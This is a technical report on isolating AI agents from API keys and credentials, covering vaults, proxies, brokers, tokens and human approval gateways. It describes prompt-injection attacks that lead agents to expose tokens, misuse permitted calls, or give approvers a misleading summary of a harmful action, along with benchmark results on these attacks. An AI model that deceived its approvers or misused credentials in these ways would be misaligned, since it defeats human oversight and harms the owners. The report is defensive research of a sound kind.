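Erasing a key means overwriting it in memory as soon as the guardian has finished with it. This shortens the time in which a leak of the guardian's memory could expose the key, but it is easy to get wrong. A compiler may remove the overwriting step because nothing reads that memory afterwards, and libraries may have made copies elsewhere. wardn stores secrets in data types that overwrite themselves when the program discards them. Erasing helps less with a key that the guardian needs every few seconds, because that key is in memory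 most of the time anyway.

OpenSSH 8.1 added a further measure, called shielding, to counter attacks such as Rambleed, in which an ordinary program infers the contents of memory it can't read directly. According to Sophos, the Rambleed researchers extracted OpenSSH private keys without administrator rights, provided the keys stayed in memory long enough. OpenSSH now encrypts each private key while it is idle, using a key derived from 16 kilobytes of random data called a "prekey". It decrypts the private key only when it needs to sign with it or save it.

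The prekey is large because these attacks misread some bits. An attacker has to recover all 131,072 bits of it correctly before trying to decrypt the private key. If each bit has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the attacker should expect about 13 errors, and will get a perfect copy only about twice in a million attempts. Someone who can read the memory accurately, such as an administrator, can get both the prekey and the encrypted private key and undo the shielding. The private key is also briefly exposed during each signature. The Hacker News (2019) reported that Damien Miller, the OpenSSH developer who wrote the change, considered it a temporary measure until hardware became safer.

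None of these measures protects keys from someone who controls the guardian itself.

### Four ways to use a key without holding it

The agent still needs to use the keys. A guardian can allow this in four ways, each of which can be misused differently.

| Way of using the key | What the agent sends | What it gets back | How it can misuse this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrypt on request | Encrypted data | The readable data | Reveal the data, or decrypt everything it can find under that key |
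| Sign on request | A message or its digest | A signature | Obtain a signature on something the owner would never approve |
| Add the credential to outgoing traffic | A request with a placeholder or no credential | The service's response | Make any request that the credential and the proxy's rules permit |
| Carry out the whole action | An action's name and its details | The result | Choose harmful details that the rules permit |

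HashiCorp's transit engine can decrypt data on request. The owner can limit an agent to the keys it needs and let it encrypt but not decrypt, which is enough for an agent that only files new records. Once an agent has the decrypted data, however, the guardian can't control what the agent does with that data. Jin and colleagues point out that such key services rely on the requesting application being trustworthy. A guardian should never use this method to give an agent an API key, because decryption would reveal the key to the agent.

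A guardian that signs on request gives away less, because nobody can work out the key from a signature. ssh-agent, which holds SSH keys, works this way. The risk is that the guardian may sign a harmful message. If it receives only a digest, it can't distinguish a harmful message from a harmless one, because both digests look random. It can require the full message and check each field, or build the message itself, but then it is carrying out almost the whole action.

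Adding the credential to outgoing traffic suits existing software, because most programs already send an API key in a web request. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a version for healthcare in which each agent's container has a sidecar, a second container running next to it, that holds all the credentials. The agent sends its request to an address on the local machine, and the sidecar adds the API key, forwards the request and returns the response. The sidecar also limits how often the agent can make requests, where they can go and how large they can be. An attacker who takes over the agent can send requests through the sidecar but doesn't get the keys.

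Docker's *Credentials* describes a setup in which the agent's environment variable contains a placeholder such as "proxy-managed", because many programs won't run if the variable is empty. When the agent sends a request to the service, a proxy on the host adds the real credential to the request's header. To do this, the proxy has to read requests that would normally be encrypted all the way to the service. Either the agent sends them to the proxy unencrypted, or the proxy decrypts them and opens its own encrypted connection to the service. In both cases the proxy can read everything the agent exchanges with that service, which makes it a more valuable target for attackers.

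The response can also leak a credential. Abdollahi and colleagues' Airlock system gives agents fake credentials and swaps in real ones for approved destinations. They warn that a service may accidentally return the real credential, for instance by repeating the request's headers. wardn searches responses for real keys and replaces them with placeholders. A filter that looks only for exact copies will miss a key that comes back in another form.

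*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a test of Corvic Security Vault, a commercial product. The agent's code made an authenticated call by naming a connector, without holding a reusable credential, and no such credential reached unrelated destinations. The researchers tested one configuration, in their own account, and made only read requests to outside services. They say that hiding a key doesn't address the remaining risks, which involve excessive permissions, the authorisation of individual actions, human approval and several other matters.

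The guardian has the most control when it carries out the whole action. For example, if an agent asks it to "publish version 2.1 of this package", the guardian checks the package's name, builds the request and contacts the registry. *Agyn* (2026), an open-source platform for running agents, gives each secret only to the container that needs it, usually an MCP server's, and never to the agent's container. A compromised MCP server can't see the agent or the other servers.

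The drawback is that somebody has to write and maintain code for every action, and all of that code handles secrets. The control also depends on how specific the actions are, because a tool that could send any request would be an ordinary proxy.

### The vault in Anthropic's Managed Agents

Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, mostly adds credentials to outgoing traffic. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that everything ran in one container at first, so code written by Claude ran next to the credentials. A prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment. An attacker who obtained the tokens stored there could start new sessions without restrictions.

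Anthropic moved the agent's tokens out of reach of the sandbox where the model's code runs. The software that calls the model and passes on its tool calls also moved out of the sandbox, and it doesn't receive the service credentials either. Anthropic had considered giving the agent narrower tokens, but that would have relied on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and Claude keeps getting more capable.

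For MCP tools, a customer's tokens stay in a vault. When Claude calls a tool, the call goes to a proxy with a session token. The proxy uses the session token to find the right credential, then calls the outside service. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), envelope encryption protects the stored credentials, and retrieving one requires a signed request token. The session token is still worth protecting because it determines which credentials the proxy uses.

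Command-line programs usually read keys from environment variables, so Anthropic later extended the vault to support them, as *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes. If a developer registers a key for the note-taking service Notion, the sandbox gets a variable containing a placeholder. The Notion program puts the placeholder in its request where the key would go. When the request leaves the sandbox, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key if the destination is on the developer's list. Requests to other permitted sites carry only the placeholder.

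Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* says a developer can let the proxy replace placeholders in requests to any destination, though Anthropic strongly recommends setting a list of allowed destinations. By default, the proxy replaces placeholders in both the headers and the body of a request, but the developer can limit it to either one. Limiting it to headers is safer, because the body often contains material the agent is working on.

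The placeholder doesn't work for every program. Some programs check the key's format when they start and may reject the placeholder. Others use the key to calculate a signature inside the sandbox, and the placeholder produces an invalid one. Others exchange a long-term secret for a temporary token, which comes back into the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic advises developers to make such exchanges themselves and put the resulting token in the vault.

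OpenAI offers a similar vault with the same limit on signing. It advises developers to keep a signing key in their own application and let the agent call the operation as a tool, so that the application carries out the action instead of adding credentials.

When an owner replaces a key in the vault, Anthropic's running sessions pick up the new one without a restart, but an OpenAI sandbox keeps the old one until the developer creates a new session. OpenAI also warns that deleting a key from the vault doesn't cancel it at the service that issued it. An owner who suspects a leak also has to revoke the key with that service.

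Anthropic's reasons for moving the tokens are convincing. Its posts report faster response times but don't include any results from attacks on the vault. The placeholder system also can't stop a manipulated agent from deleting Notion pages if the key allows it.

### CapSeal's narrower permissions

Jin and colleagues designed CapSeal to give the agent less freedom than this. Before it can use a key, the agent has to ask CapSeal's guardian, the broker, for permission to take a specific action. If the policy allows it, the agent gets a handle, a reference that works only within its own session. The agent later sends the handle with the details of its request, and the broker checks both before using the key.

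For web requests over HTTP, Jin and colleagues reject a general proxy because the agent could use it to redirect a request, change its contents or smuggle out a credential through a loosely checked field. CapSeal's broker instead permits only certain kinds of request. In one example, the agent may use an OpenAI key only to send POST requests, which submit data, to a single path on a single host. The body must match a schema that defines which fields it may contain and their types.

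The broker first checks the request type, host and path, then the size and headers. It refuses any request where the agent has supplied its own authorisation header. If the body doesn't match the schema, the broker refuses the request before using the key. Checking the schema can confirm that a message field contains text, but not that the text is harmless. The broker also removes credentials from the response.

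For SSH, Jin and colleagues reject signing on request. An agent with access to a signing service or a forwarded ssh-agent socket could use the key for logins that the guardian can't easily limit. Making this safe would require restrictions on forwarding (passing the signing service along to another machine). Jin and colleagues consider these hard to enforce because the guardian would have to track how each login develops.

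CapSeal's broker therefore logs in and runs the command itself. The permission names the host and user, gives a template for the start of the command, and limits the number of arguments and the size of the output. The broker also compares the server's public key with the one recorded in the permission, so a different machine can't impersonate the server by using its name. Existing tools that rely on forwarding will need changes, which Jin and colleagues accept in exchange for a clearer boundary. A loose command template could still let the agent do a great deal.

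The CapSeal paper compares CapSeal with two baselines, described only as systems that give the agent the secret directly. Each system went through three scenarios over HTTP and three over SSH: a legitimate task, a prompt asking the agent to reveal the key, and a prompt asking it to use the key somewhere off limits. The prompts came from fixed templates.

| Outcome | Two baselines | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
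| HTTP key leaked | 100% in each | 0% |
| SSH key leaked | 0% in each | 0% |
| Unauthorised use, HTTP and SSH | 0% in each | 0% |
| Legitimate task completed, HTTP and SSH | 100% in each | 100% |

The HTTP result is good evidence that the prototype does its basic job. An agent that never receives a key can't print it unless the broker returns it in a response or an error message, and in these trials the broker didn't. The 100% for the baselines comes from prompts that asked directly for the key, so it is weak evidence of how often agents leak keys in ordinary use.

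The SSH results can't show an improvement, since the baselines leaked nothing either. The case against signing on request therefore rests on Jin and colleagues' argument, not on this test. The test also doesn't compare CapSeal with a general proxy, so it doesn't measure how much the schema and path rules add.

The baselines produced no unauthorised use even though their agents held the keys, which is odd, and Jin and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps the model declined, or the targets refused the requests. Either way, the test provides no evidence that CapSeal reduces unauthorised use. The confidence interval for each zero extends to 3.7%, as it would with about 100 trials, so the test could have missed occasional failures. The researchers also counted only the wrong host, path or command as unauthorised, and didn't include a harmful request to a permitted destination.

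## Checking tokens and deciding whether a call is permitted

An agent that doesn't hold a key can still ask the guardian to do anything with it. Before using the key, the guardian has to establish who is asking and then decide whether they may make that particular call. Kodathala (2026) observes in *aiAuthZ* that most deployed agents leave both judgements to the model, which is only instructed to stay within policy. A guardian can instead verify the caller's identity with cryptography and check the call against fixed rules.

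It needs both. The token in the 2025 GitHub incident, for example, would have passed any identity check.

When the agent runs on the same machine as the guardian, the guardian can check with the kernel which user account is making the call. A token adds information the kernel doesn't have, such as the person the agent is acting for, the task and the time limit.

### The parts of a token and the checks on them

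Many systems use JSON Web Tokens, which have a header, a set of named values called claims, and a signature. The claims usually give the issuer, the user, the intended recipient and the expiry time, and often the scope and a unique identifier. Each request usually includes its own nonce, since an agent may use one token many times. The guardian checks these parts in roughly the following order.

| Check | What the guardian compares | Attack it stops |
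|---|---|---|
| Signature | The signature with the issuer's key | Someone invents a token or edits a real one |
| Issuer | The issuer's name with a list of trusted issuers | Someone runs their own issuer and signs tokens with it |
| Intended recipient | The recipient's name with the guardian's own | A service that receives a token uses it somewhere else |
| Expiry | The expiry time with the clock | Someone finds an old token in a log or backup |
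| Nonce | The request's nonce with those already used | Someone copies a request and sends it again |
| Revocation | The token's identifier with a list or record of cancelled tokens | Someone uses a stolen token after its owner has reported the theft |
| Scope | The permitted actions and targets with the request | An agent with permission to read tries to publish |
| Policy | The call's arguments with the guardian's rules | A manipulated agent fills in a permitted kind of call with harmful details |

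The guardian reads the issuer's name before checking the signature, because the name determines which key to use. It should take that key from its own settings rather than from the token, where a forger could put any key.

A request has to pass every check, so the order of the checks doesn't change which requests succeed, but it does affect how much work the guardian does and what side effects the checks have. If the guardian recorded nonces before checking signatures, a stranger could fill its memory with invented ones. The guardian should check for revocation late, because a token can be revoked while the other checks run. If the guardian can't complete a check, perhaps because the revocation record is unavailable, it should refuse the request.

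### Signing every message from the user

When several people can write to the same agent, a token issued at the start of a session doesn't show who sent the latest instruction. Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, therefore requires a signature on each message.

The signature is an HMAC, a short tag computed from a message and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce the right tag, and changing the message changes the tag. Each user shares a different key with the gateway. To send a message, the user's software takes three steps:

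1. It computes a SHA-256 digest of the message's content.
2. It puts the user identifier, session identifier, digest, a random nonce and the current time into a JSON record. It sorts the fields and removes spaces, so that both sides work on identical bytes.
3. It computes HMAC-SHA256(user's key, record) and sends the tag with the message.

The gateway first checks that the time is within its window, 300 seconds by default. It then computes the tag itself and compares the result with the tag it received. The comparison runs in constant time, so its duration doesn't reveal how much of a wrong tag was correct. Finally, the gateway checks that the nonce is new.

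The first valid message ties the session to its sender, and the gateway rejects messages from anyone else in that session. Each later valid message becomes the active one, and the agent has to include that message's identifier in every tool call. If a web page or another user's message contains a claim that the owner approved something, the claim doesn't change whose permissions apply.

The signature covers only what the user wrote and doesn't extend to the agent's later actions. If an owner asks for a summary of a web page that contains a prompt injection, the agent's next call still carries the owner's authority, and only the policy can stop it. The active message also expires, so an agent working overnight would need a longer limit or another way to show its authority.

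Kodathala assumes that nobody discloses the users' keys. If an agent could read its user's key, it could sign its own instructions, so the signing software needs the same isolation as the guardian. And because the gateway has a copy of every key, an outsider can't tell from a valid tag whether the user or the gateway created it.

### How many nonces the guardian has to remember

The guardian must store each nonce for as long as the message containing it would pass the time check. If 50 messages arrive each second and each stays valid for 300 seconds, it holds 50 × 300 = 15,000 nonces.

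This assumes that no message has a future timestamp. But a sender's clock may be fast or slow, so a guardian may accept timestamps up to 300 seconds before or after its own time. A message stamped 300 seconds ahead then stays valid for 600 seconds after it arrives, and the store may need to hold 50 × 600 = 30,000 nonces. If the guardian deleted every nonce 300 seconds after arrival, someone could resend that message during the remaining 300 seconds.

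It is safer to delete each nonce 300 seconds after the time stated in its message. At this rate, the store then holds about 15,000 entries while most clocks are roughly right, and never more than 30,000. At 100 bytes each, 30,000 entries take up only 3 megabytes.

Two copies of a message are harder to handle when they arrive at once. If the guardian looks up the nonce and saves it in separate steps, both copies may pass the lookup before the nonce is saved. aiAuthZ uses a single indivisible operation that saves the nonce only if it is absent, so only one copy is accepted. Guardians that share the work across several machines also need a common nonce store, or each could accept the same message once.

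### Rules for the call's arguments

Scope usually describes a kind of action, such as sending email. Policy can also cover the details, such as who receives it. aiAuthZ applies its policy in three stages:

1. The role gate checks whether the user's role (owner, member, guest or system) may use the tool. The default is to refuse any tool that the policy doesn't mention.
2. The argument gate checks file paths, web addresses, message recipients and the size of anything the agent wants to write.
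3. The rate gate counts permitted calls to each tool in fixed periods and refuses any over the limit. Refused calls don't count, so an attacker can't use up the allowance with them.

A member with permission to use the web tool still can't fetch anything while the list of permitted addresses is empty. The gateway returns a specific reason for each refusal, such as a forbidden path. Kodathala measured such decisions at 0.03 milliseconds or less, which is negligible next to a model call lasting a second or more.

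The guardian must also execute the same request it checked. *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's proposed architecture published by the network company Cloudflare, has the guardian build a complete, fixed copy of the request, including its recipient and any argument that affects scope. The guardian checks that copy and then executes it.

Silverlock also has a rule that depends on what the agent has already done. Each task starts with a maximum set of permissions, which can only shrink while the task runs. For example, an agent that reads protected financial records might lose access to outside addresses but still be able to post a summary to an internal channel. The guardian holds back the records until every part of the system has applied the restriction. aiAuthZ checks each call separately, except when applying rate limits, so it could allow both the read and a later message to a permitted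 outside address.

### Tokens that need a matching key

A thief can use a stolen bearer token until it expires or its issuer revokes it. A key-bound token also requires proof that the sender has a particular private key. The internet standard for this, Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, works as follows:

1. The client creates a key pair and signs its request for a token with the private key.
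2. The issuer ties the new token to the public key, often by including a digest of that key in the token.
3. For every request, the client signs a new proof. It contains the request's HTTP method and web address, the time, a unique identifier and a digest of the token.
4. The receiving server checks the signature and the proof's contents, and confirms that the key in the proof is the one tied to the token.

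Each proof contains a unique identifier, which is a nonce in the usual sense because the server can refuse to accept it twice. Fett and colleagues use "nonce" for a different, optional value that the server supplies and may accept repeatedly. That value prevents someone with temporary access to the key from preparing proofs for use much later.

The guardian should be the client that holds the private key, so that a token leaked into the agent's context or a log is useless by itself. If the agent's software held the key, code running there could make valid proofs, which DPoP explicitly doesn't protect against.

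A DPoP proof doesn't cover the body of a request, most of its headers or anything after the question mark in its web address. In MCP, an agent typically sends every tool call with the same method to the same address and puts the tool's arguments in the body, so the proof for a harmless search would look much like the proof for a deletion. Encryption protects the body in transit, but the guardian still has to check the arguments itself.

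### Exchanging a broad token for a narrow one

A guardian that holds a user's broad token shouldn't use it for every task. It can get a narrower one through OAuth token exchange, which is a standard. The guardian sends the user's token to the issuer, states which service and scope it needs, and can include a second token that identifies the agent. The issuer returns a new token that may identify both the user and the agent. In the publishing example, the guardian could use a token covering all of a user's packages to get one that covers a single package for ten minutes.

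If the agent passes work to another agent, the next token can list both agents. The service's log can then show which agent acted and for whom, and the owner can withdraw an agent's access without locking out the user.

Silverlock notes that the issuer's policy determines what the new token allows. Token exchange can narrow a token's scope but doesn't guarantee it, so the guardian should check the scope of the token it receives.

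### What the current MCP rules require

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), dated 28 July 2026, is the latest version of MCP's rules for tokens. Support for the rules is optional. Servers that communicate over HTTP should follow them, but local servers that use standard input and output should take credentials from their environment instead, so keys can still sit in environment variables on developers' own machines.

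Under these rules, the client sends a bearer token in a header with every HTTP request and never puts it in the web address. The server must confirm that the token is valid and intended for that server. It returns error 401 if the token is invalid or expired, and normally error 403 if the token's scope is too narrow.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing the client's token on to another service, so the server must get a separate token for that service. A guardian that acts as an MCP server should therefore accept one token from the agent and use a different one to call outside services, which makes the agent's token useless anywhere else. The document recommends that issuers keep tokens short-lived but doesn't require it.

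The July release also strengthened the login process. Clients must check the issuer's name, when the issuer includes it, before exchanging a login code for a token (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This stops a dishonest issuer from tricking a client into sending it a code from an honest one. Clients also can't use credentials registered with one issuer at another.

After a 403 error, the client can request a new token that combines its earlier scopes with the missing ones. This avoids repeated logins, but the token may grow broader as the task goes on. Silverlock would allow such requests only within the maximum set for the task. HTTP requests must now also name the tool in a header, so a guardian can refuse a tool without reading the body. A guardian with rules about arguments still has to read the body, and should confirm that the header and body name the same tool.

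MCP's core rules still use bearer tokens. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, August 2026) lists finalizing DPoP as future work, along with a standard way to identify agents whose user isn't present. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up, so a guardian shouldn't assume that a server performs all of the current checks.

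### Macaroons

Token exchange requires a request to the issuer each time a token is narrowed. Macaroons, a token format that Google researchers introduced in 2014, let the holder narrow a token without contacting the issuer. They use a chain of HMACs in which each tag becomes the key for the next.

Suppose the guardian has a secret key K and wants to give an agent access to one software package. It computes a tag for the macaroon's identifier and then one for the condition:

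- t₀ = HMAC(K, "macaroon 81")
- t₁ = HMAC(t₀, "package = parser")

The agent receives the identifier, the condition and t₁, but not K or t₀. It later starts a sub-agent that only needs to read the package, so it adds a second condition:

- t₂ = HMAC(t₁, "action = read")

The sub-agent receives the identifier, both conditions and t₂. When it makes a request, the guardian recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with t₂. The guardian then checks that the request meets both conditions.

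The sub-agent would need t₁ to remove "action = read", and it can't compute t₁ from t₂. It could add a condition such as "action = publish", but the guardian requires every condition to hold, so the macaroon would permit nothing. The guardian should also refuse a macaroon containing a condition it can't interpret.

This would be useful for coding agents, whose sub-agents received all of their parent's permissions in Li and colleagues' tests. But the parent has to choose to narrow the token, and a manipulated parent could hand over its own token unchanged. The guardian should therefore make the first macaroon as narrow as the task allows. A basic macaroon is also a bearer token, so anyone who copies it can use it.

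Certificates can also enforce this rule. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026), each agent's certificate states its limits, and the verifier checks that no certificate in a chain exceeds the one above it. The permitted number of further delegations must also fall at each step, so chains can't continue indefinitely. Anyone with the public keys can check a certificate, without the secret needed to check a macaroon.

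### Fast checks or immediate revocation

A self-contained token contains everything needed to check it except the issuer's key and the time. The guardian can verify it without contacting a database, but a token that its owner has cancelled still passes this check until it expires. If the owner cancels it with ten minutes left, an agent making one call a second can make another 600 calls. Shorter lifetimes reduce that number but require more frequent renewal.

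Zhou's certificates are mostly self-contained, and verifying one takes about 97 microseconds in the basic version. Each includes a digest of the agent's list of tools, so an agent that gains a tool no longer matches its certificate. For closed-source tools, the digest covers only the public description, so a change in the code can go unnoticed. Verification ends with a revocation check, which is only as current as the verifier's information.

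In *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026), by contrast, the guardian issues a signed permission for a single action, and the permission works only if it matches a record in the guardian's database. Someone who stole only the signing key could forge a permission but couldn't create the matching record.

The user first approves a list of actions. For each call, the guardian then makes three checks and saves the result of each:

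1. It ties the proposed action to the current session.
2. It reserves one use from the user's allowance and issues a permission tied to the caller's key.
3. When the caller presents the permission, it changes the record from "issued" to "claimed". Only one attempt can succeed.

At each check, the guardian confirms that the user's approval is still active. Just before sending a request, it also confirms that the request's contents haven't changed and, where necessary, that the data at the outside service is still in the state the user approved. A cancellation therefore blocks any request the guardian hasn't yet committed to sending, but it can't recall one that has already been sent.

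| | Self-contained token | Token that must match a record |
|---|---|---|
| What the guardian needs | The issuer's key and the time | The current record as well |
| Measured cost | About 0.1 milliseconds to verify Zhou's basic certificate | About 0.6 milliseconds for one database operation in AID-Guard, but 3.9 seconds for its whole process |
| When cancellation takes effect | At expiry, or when the guardian receives an updated revocation list | At the next check |
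| If the database is unavailable | Checks can continue | The guardian has to refuse |

These timings come from different systems and don't measure the same work. AID-Guard raised the median time for a successful action from 2.9 to 6.8 seconds, but most of the extra time went on repeated checks and on saving each step to disk. With one program writing to the database, 99% of operations finished within 0.7 milliseconds, but that time limit rose to 105 milliseconds with eight programs because they waited for each other.

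A guardian serving one developer could probably do a simple record lookup for every call. Self-contained tokens make more sense when many machines must check them or the database is far away. A guardian can also combine the two by keeping a short list of cancelled tokens and deleting each entry when its token would have expired.

### The cost of exact permissions

Tong and colleagues also tested AID-Guard's approved lists on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks that includes prompt injections. The strictest list allowed each approved call once, with exactly the approved arguments.

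| Model | Harmful outcomes in 144 attack runs, without and with AID-Guard | Ordinary tasks completed out of 48, without and with AID-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1 and 0 | 41 and 20 |
| Qwen3 Max | 7 and 0 | 42 and 25 |

That is a lot to give up to prevent eight harmful outcomes. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognize it, also prevented all eight with DeepSeek, and the agent still completed 41 tasks. However, spotlighting relies on the model. When the researchers pushed Qwen to attempt 44 harmful sequences, 29 succeeded with spotlighting and none with AID-Guard.

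Of the 38 failures that occurred only with AID-Guard, 33 involved a permitted function with arguments that didn't match the list. In a separate run, the researchers compared the strict list with one that specified types of argument and allowed three uses. The looser list raised completed tasks from 12 to 22 with DeepSeek and from 17 to 26 with Qwen, and no attack succeeded under either list.

The approved lists came from the benchmark's own solutions. A real user wouldn't know the correct calls in advance, so writing a list that is both safe and usable would be harder than these results suggest.

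### The Agent Authenticator's keys and mandates

In aiAuthZ and AID-Guard, an attacker who takes over the guardian can bypass its rules. In the Agent Authenticator, which Ganesan has designed but not fully built, the outside service also checks the user's limits.

The guardian creates a separate key pair for each agent at each service, so a key for GitHub doesn't work at a package registry. The software that launches the agent takes the service's address from the live connection, so the model can't choose which address a signature covers. If an agent is lured to an imitation site, none of its keys will work there.

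A person then signs a mandate for each key. The mandate states which services and actions the key may be used for, its expiry date, whether the agent may delegate to others, and which actions need fresh approval each time. The person signs with an ordinary passkey. A passkey normally signs a random value from a website, but here it signs a digest of the mandate, so existing devices would work.

The mandate also sets a minimum level of protection for the agent's key. Ganesan defines four levels, from keys held in ordinary software (level 0) to keys held in protected hardware that also isolates the agent's code (level 3). A registry could require level 2 for publishing without having to understand each manufacturer's security chip.

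To log in, the agent asks the guardian to sign a statement containing the service's address, a fresh challenge, the requested action, a digest of the mandate and a counter that rises with every signature. The service checks that the key is registered and still valid, then checks the address, challenge, signature and counter. It also checks that the mandate permits the action, that the key has enough protection, and that a person has approved the action if necessary. If every check passes, it issues a short-lived DPoP token.

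A compromised guardian could still misuse everything the mandate allows, but it couldn't widen the mandate, because the approver's passkey is separate and the service has its own copy of the terms.

The counter could cause the service to revoke a key that nobody has copied. If the counter fails to rise, the service treats the key as copied and revokes it. This might happen when an agent sends several requests at once and they arrive out of order, unless the guardian sends them one at a time.

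The larger obstacle is adoption, since services would have to check mandates. Ganesan tries to reduce the work by fitting the design to MCP, token exchange, Git and SSH. If a service supports none of these, the guardian would obtain an ordinary token and keep it from the model, but the service would not enforce the mandate. Ganesan's security analysis is an informal argument, and no one has yet measured the design's speed or how often it would interrupt people.

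## Routing approval requests to a person

Some tool calls are too risky to allow automatically but too useful to forbid, so the guardian holds them for an approver. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval gives protection only if a compromised agent cannot produce it and it covers exactly the action that then takes place. They built a prototype gateway, ASU, that tries to meet both conditions.

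### The states of an approval

Suppose a coding agent asks to publish version 2.1 of a package called parser, and the policy requires approval for publishing. The request then moves through these states:

| State | What the guardian does |
|---|---|
| Held | Saves the complete call with an expiry time, and gives the agent only an identifier for it |
| Shown | Sends the approver a summary that it has written from the saved call |
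| Decided | Checks who is answering, and saves the approval or refusal |
| Used | Marks the approval as used and carries out the saved call |
| Expired | Refuses the call, because nobody answered or the agent didn't use the approval in time |

In ASU, the agent collects the result by sending the identifier back. The gateway changes the record from "approved" to "consumed" in one indivisible step, so the agent can't use one approval twice. The gateway always executes its own saved copy, and it refuses the call if the agent sends different arguments with the identifier. Tong and colleagues' AID-Guard uses up the approver's confirmation in the same database operation that issues the permission, so no unused confirmation is left for anyone to replay.

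In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, an approval still counts as used if the tool then fails. This is sensible because the failed call may already have had some effect that the approver may not want to repeat. A crash at this point is harder to handle because the guardian may not know whether the call went through.

The approver may also be asleep or in a meeting. *xChk* (2026) describes a gateway that first notifies a preferred approver, for instance by Slack or text message, then tries other people if the first doesn't answer. The gateway won't create a request that needs more approvals than there are people available to give them. After an approval, the agent has about 15 minutes to retry the same action.

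The guardian should tell the agent whether the approver refused a call or the approval request timed out. Codex makes this distinction because a timeout doesn't show that an action was unsafe (OpenAI's *Auto-review*). After a refusal, it instructs the agent not to pursue the same result by another route. But sometimes the approver objects only to one command, not to the whole approach. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends letting users say which of these they are rejecting.

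Many agent frameworks don't yet handle these states properly. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten of them. In four of the eight where they could test this, the call could still be changed after a person had approved it. None of the ten produced an approval record that an outsider could verify.

### Tying an approval to one action

An approval for "the payment" or "this session" leaves the agent free to choose the details later. To prevent this, the guardian gets the approver's signature on a digest of the complete action. As with aiAuthZ's signed messages, the exact bytes matter: `{"payee": "Alder Ltd", "amount": "40.00"}` and `{"amount":"40.00","payee":"Alder Ltd"}` describe the same payment but have different digests. The guardian therefore puts every action into a fixed format first. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway takes five steps:

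1. It standardises the values. It writes file paths out in full, puts email addresses in lower case and splits shell commands into separate arguments. It refuses any argument that the tool's definition doesn't include.
2. It writes the action in a published fixed format, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme.
3. It computes the action's digest: h = SHA-256(action in the fixed format).
4. It puts h into a second record with the approval's identifier and a nonce, and computes c = SHA-256(second record in the fixed format).
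5. It sends c to the approver's device as the challenge for a passkey to sign.

If the agent changes the amount from 40 to 400, both h and c change, so the signature no longer matches and the payment needs a new approval. The identifier and nonce prevent anyone from reusing the signature for an identical payment.

Every program that recomputes the digest has to follow the same formatting rules. *ZeroGate* (2026) also sorts field names and rejects values that JSON can't represent, such as infinity. It doesn't present its format as a standard that programs in other languages could reproduce. This matters little if only the guardian checks the digest, but if an outside service checks it too, valid approvals could fail.

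When an action needs fresh approval in Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, the guardian sends a summary of it to the approver's device. The approver's passkey signs a digest of the whole login statement, and the outside service verifies this signature along with the agent's own. A compromised guardian therefore couldn't invent an approval, although it might still show the approver a misleading summary. In ASU, the gateway itself verifies the approver's signature and keeps it as a receipt, which anyone with the approver's public key can check later.

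Kodathala and colleagues compare this with EU technical standards for online payments from 2018. Under those rules, the code that confirms a payment must be linked to its amount and payee. The payer has to see both, and changing either one invalidates the code. Those two details largely determine what a payment does, but an email also has a subject, a body, attachments and perhaps several recipients. In a simulation where the gateway tied approvals to every argument, 20% of attacks succeeded when it showed approvers only the payee and amount, compared with 6% when it showed them everything.

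The digest also covers only what is in the call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that someone who approves the command `python3 setup.py` approves whatever code the script contains. A guardian that publishes packages could include a digest of the package file in the action, so that replacing the file would invalidate the approval.

### Why the guardian writes the summary

A prompt-injected agent can describe a harmful action as the one its user wanted. Binding the approval to the real action doesn't help if the approver read a description of a different one. The guardian should therefore write the summary the approver reads, using the call it has saved.

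Kodathala and colleagues tested this on 609 pairs of user tasks and attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark. In each, the agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting something else. A simulated approver compared the summary it saw with the task. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the summary and 3% when the gateway did.

The gateway's summary also included the agent's explanation, in a box marked as untrusted. A second simulated approver believed the agent's words whenever it saw them, and attacks against it still succeeded 54% of the time. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%. Leaving it out is probably safest, though an approver may sometimes need to know the reason for a request.

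The researchers also asked 15 language models to act as approvers. The models refused 30% of harmful actions when they had only the agent's description, and 98% when they had the gateway's summary. In one case, the agent's description of an email left out a recipient. All 15 models approved the email when shown the description and refused it when shown the summary. The models also refused 16% of harmless actions, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without those refusals, the figure would have been about 2%.

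ASU's summary lists every recipient in its title, makes invisible characters visible, and flags commands that contain code. It also keeps agent-chosen names separate from the gateway's own labels. These details matter because the agent still controls the values in the call and can choose ones that are hard to read.

Those tests involved no people, but Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) did test people in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, which looks at a problem that an accurate summary of one call can't solve. In their example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, and nothing in the request shows where the file's contents came from.

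Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Each person used one of four prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
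| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

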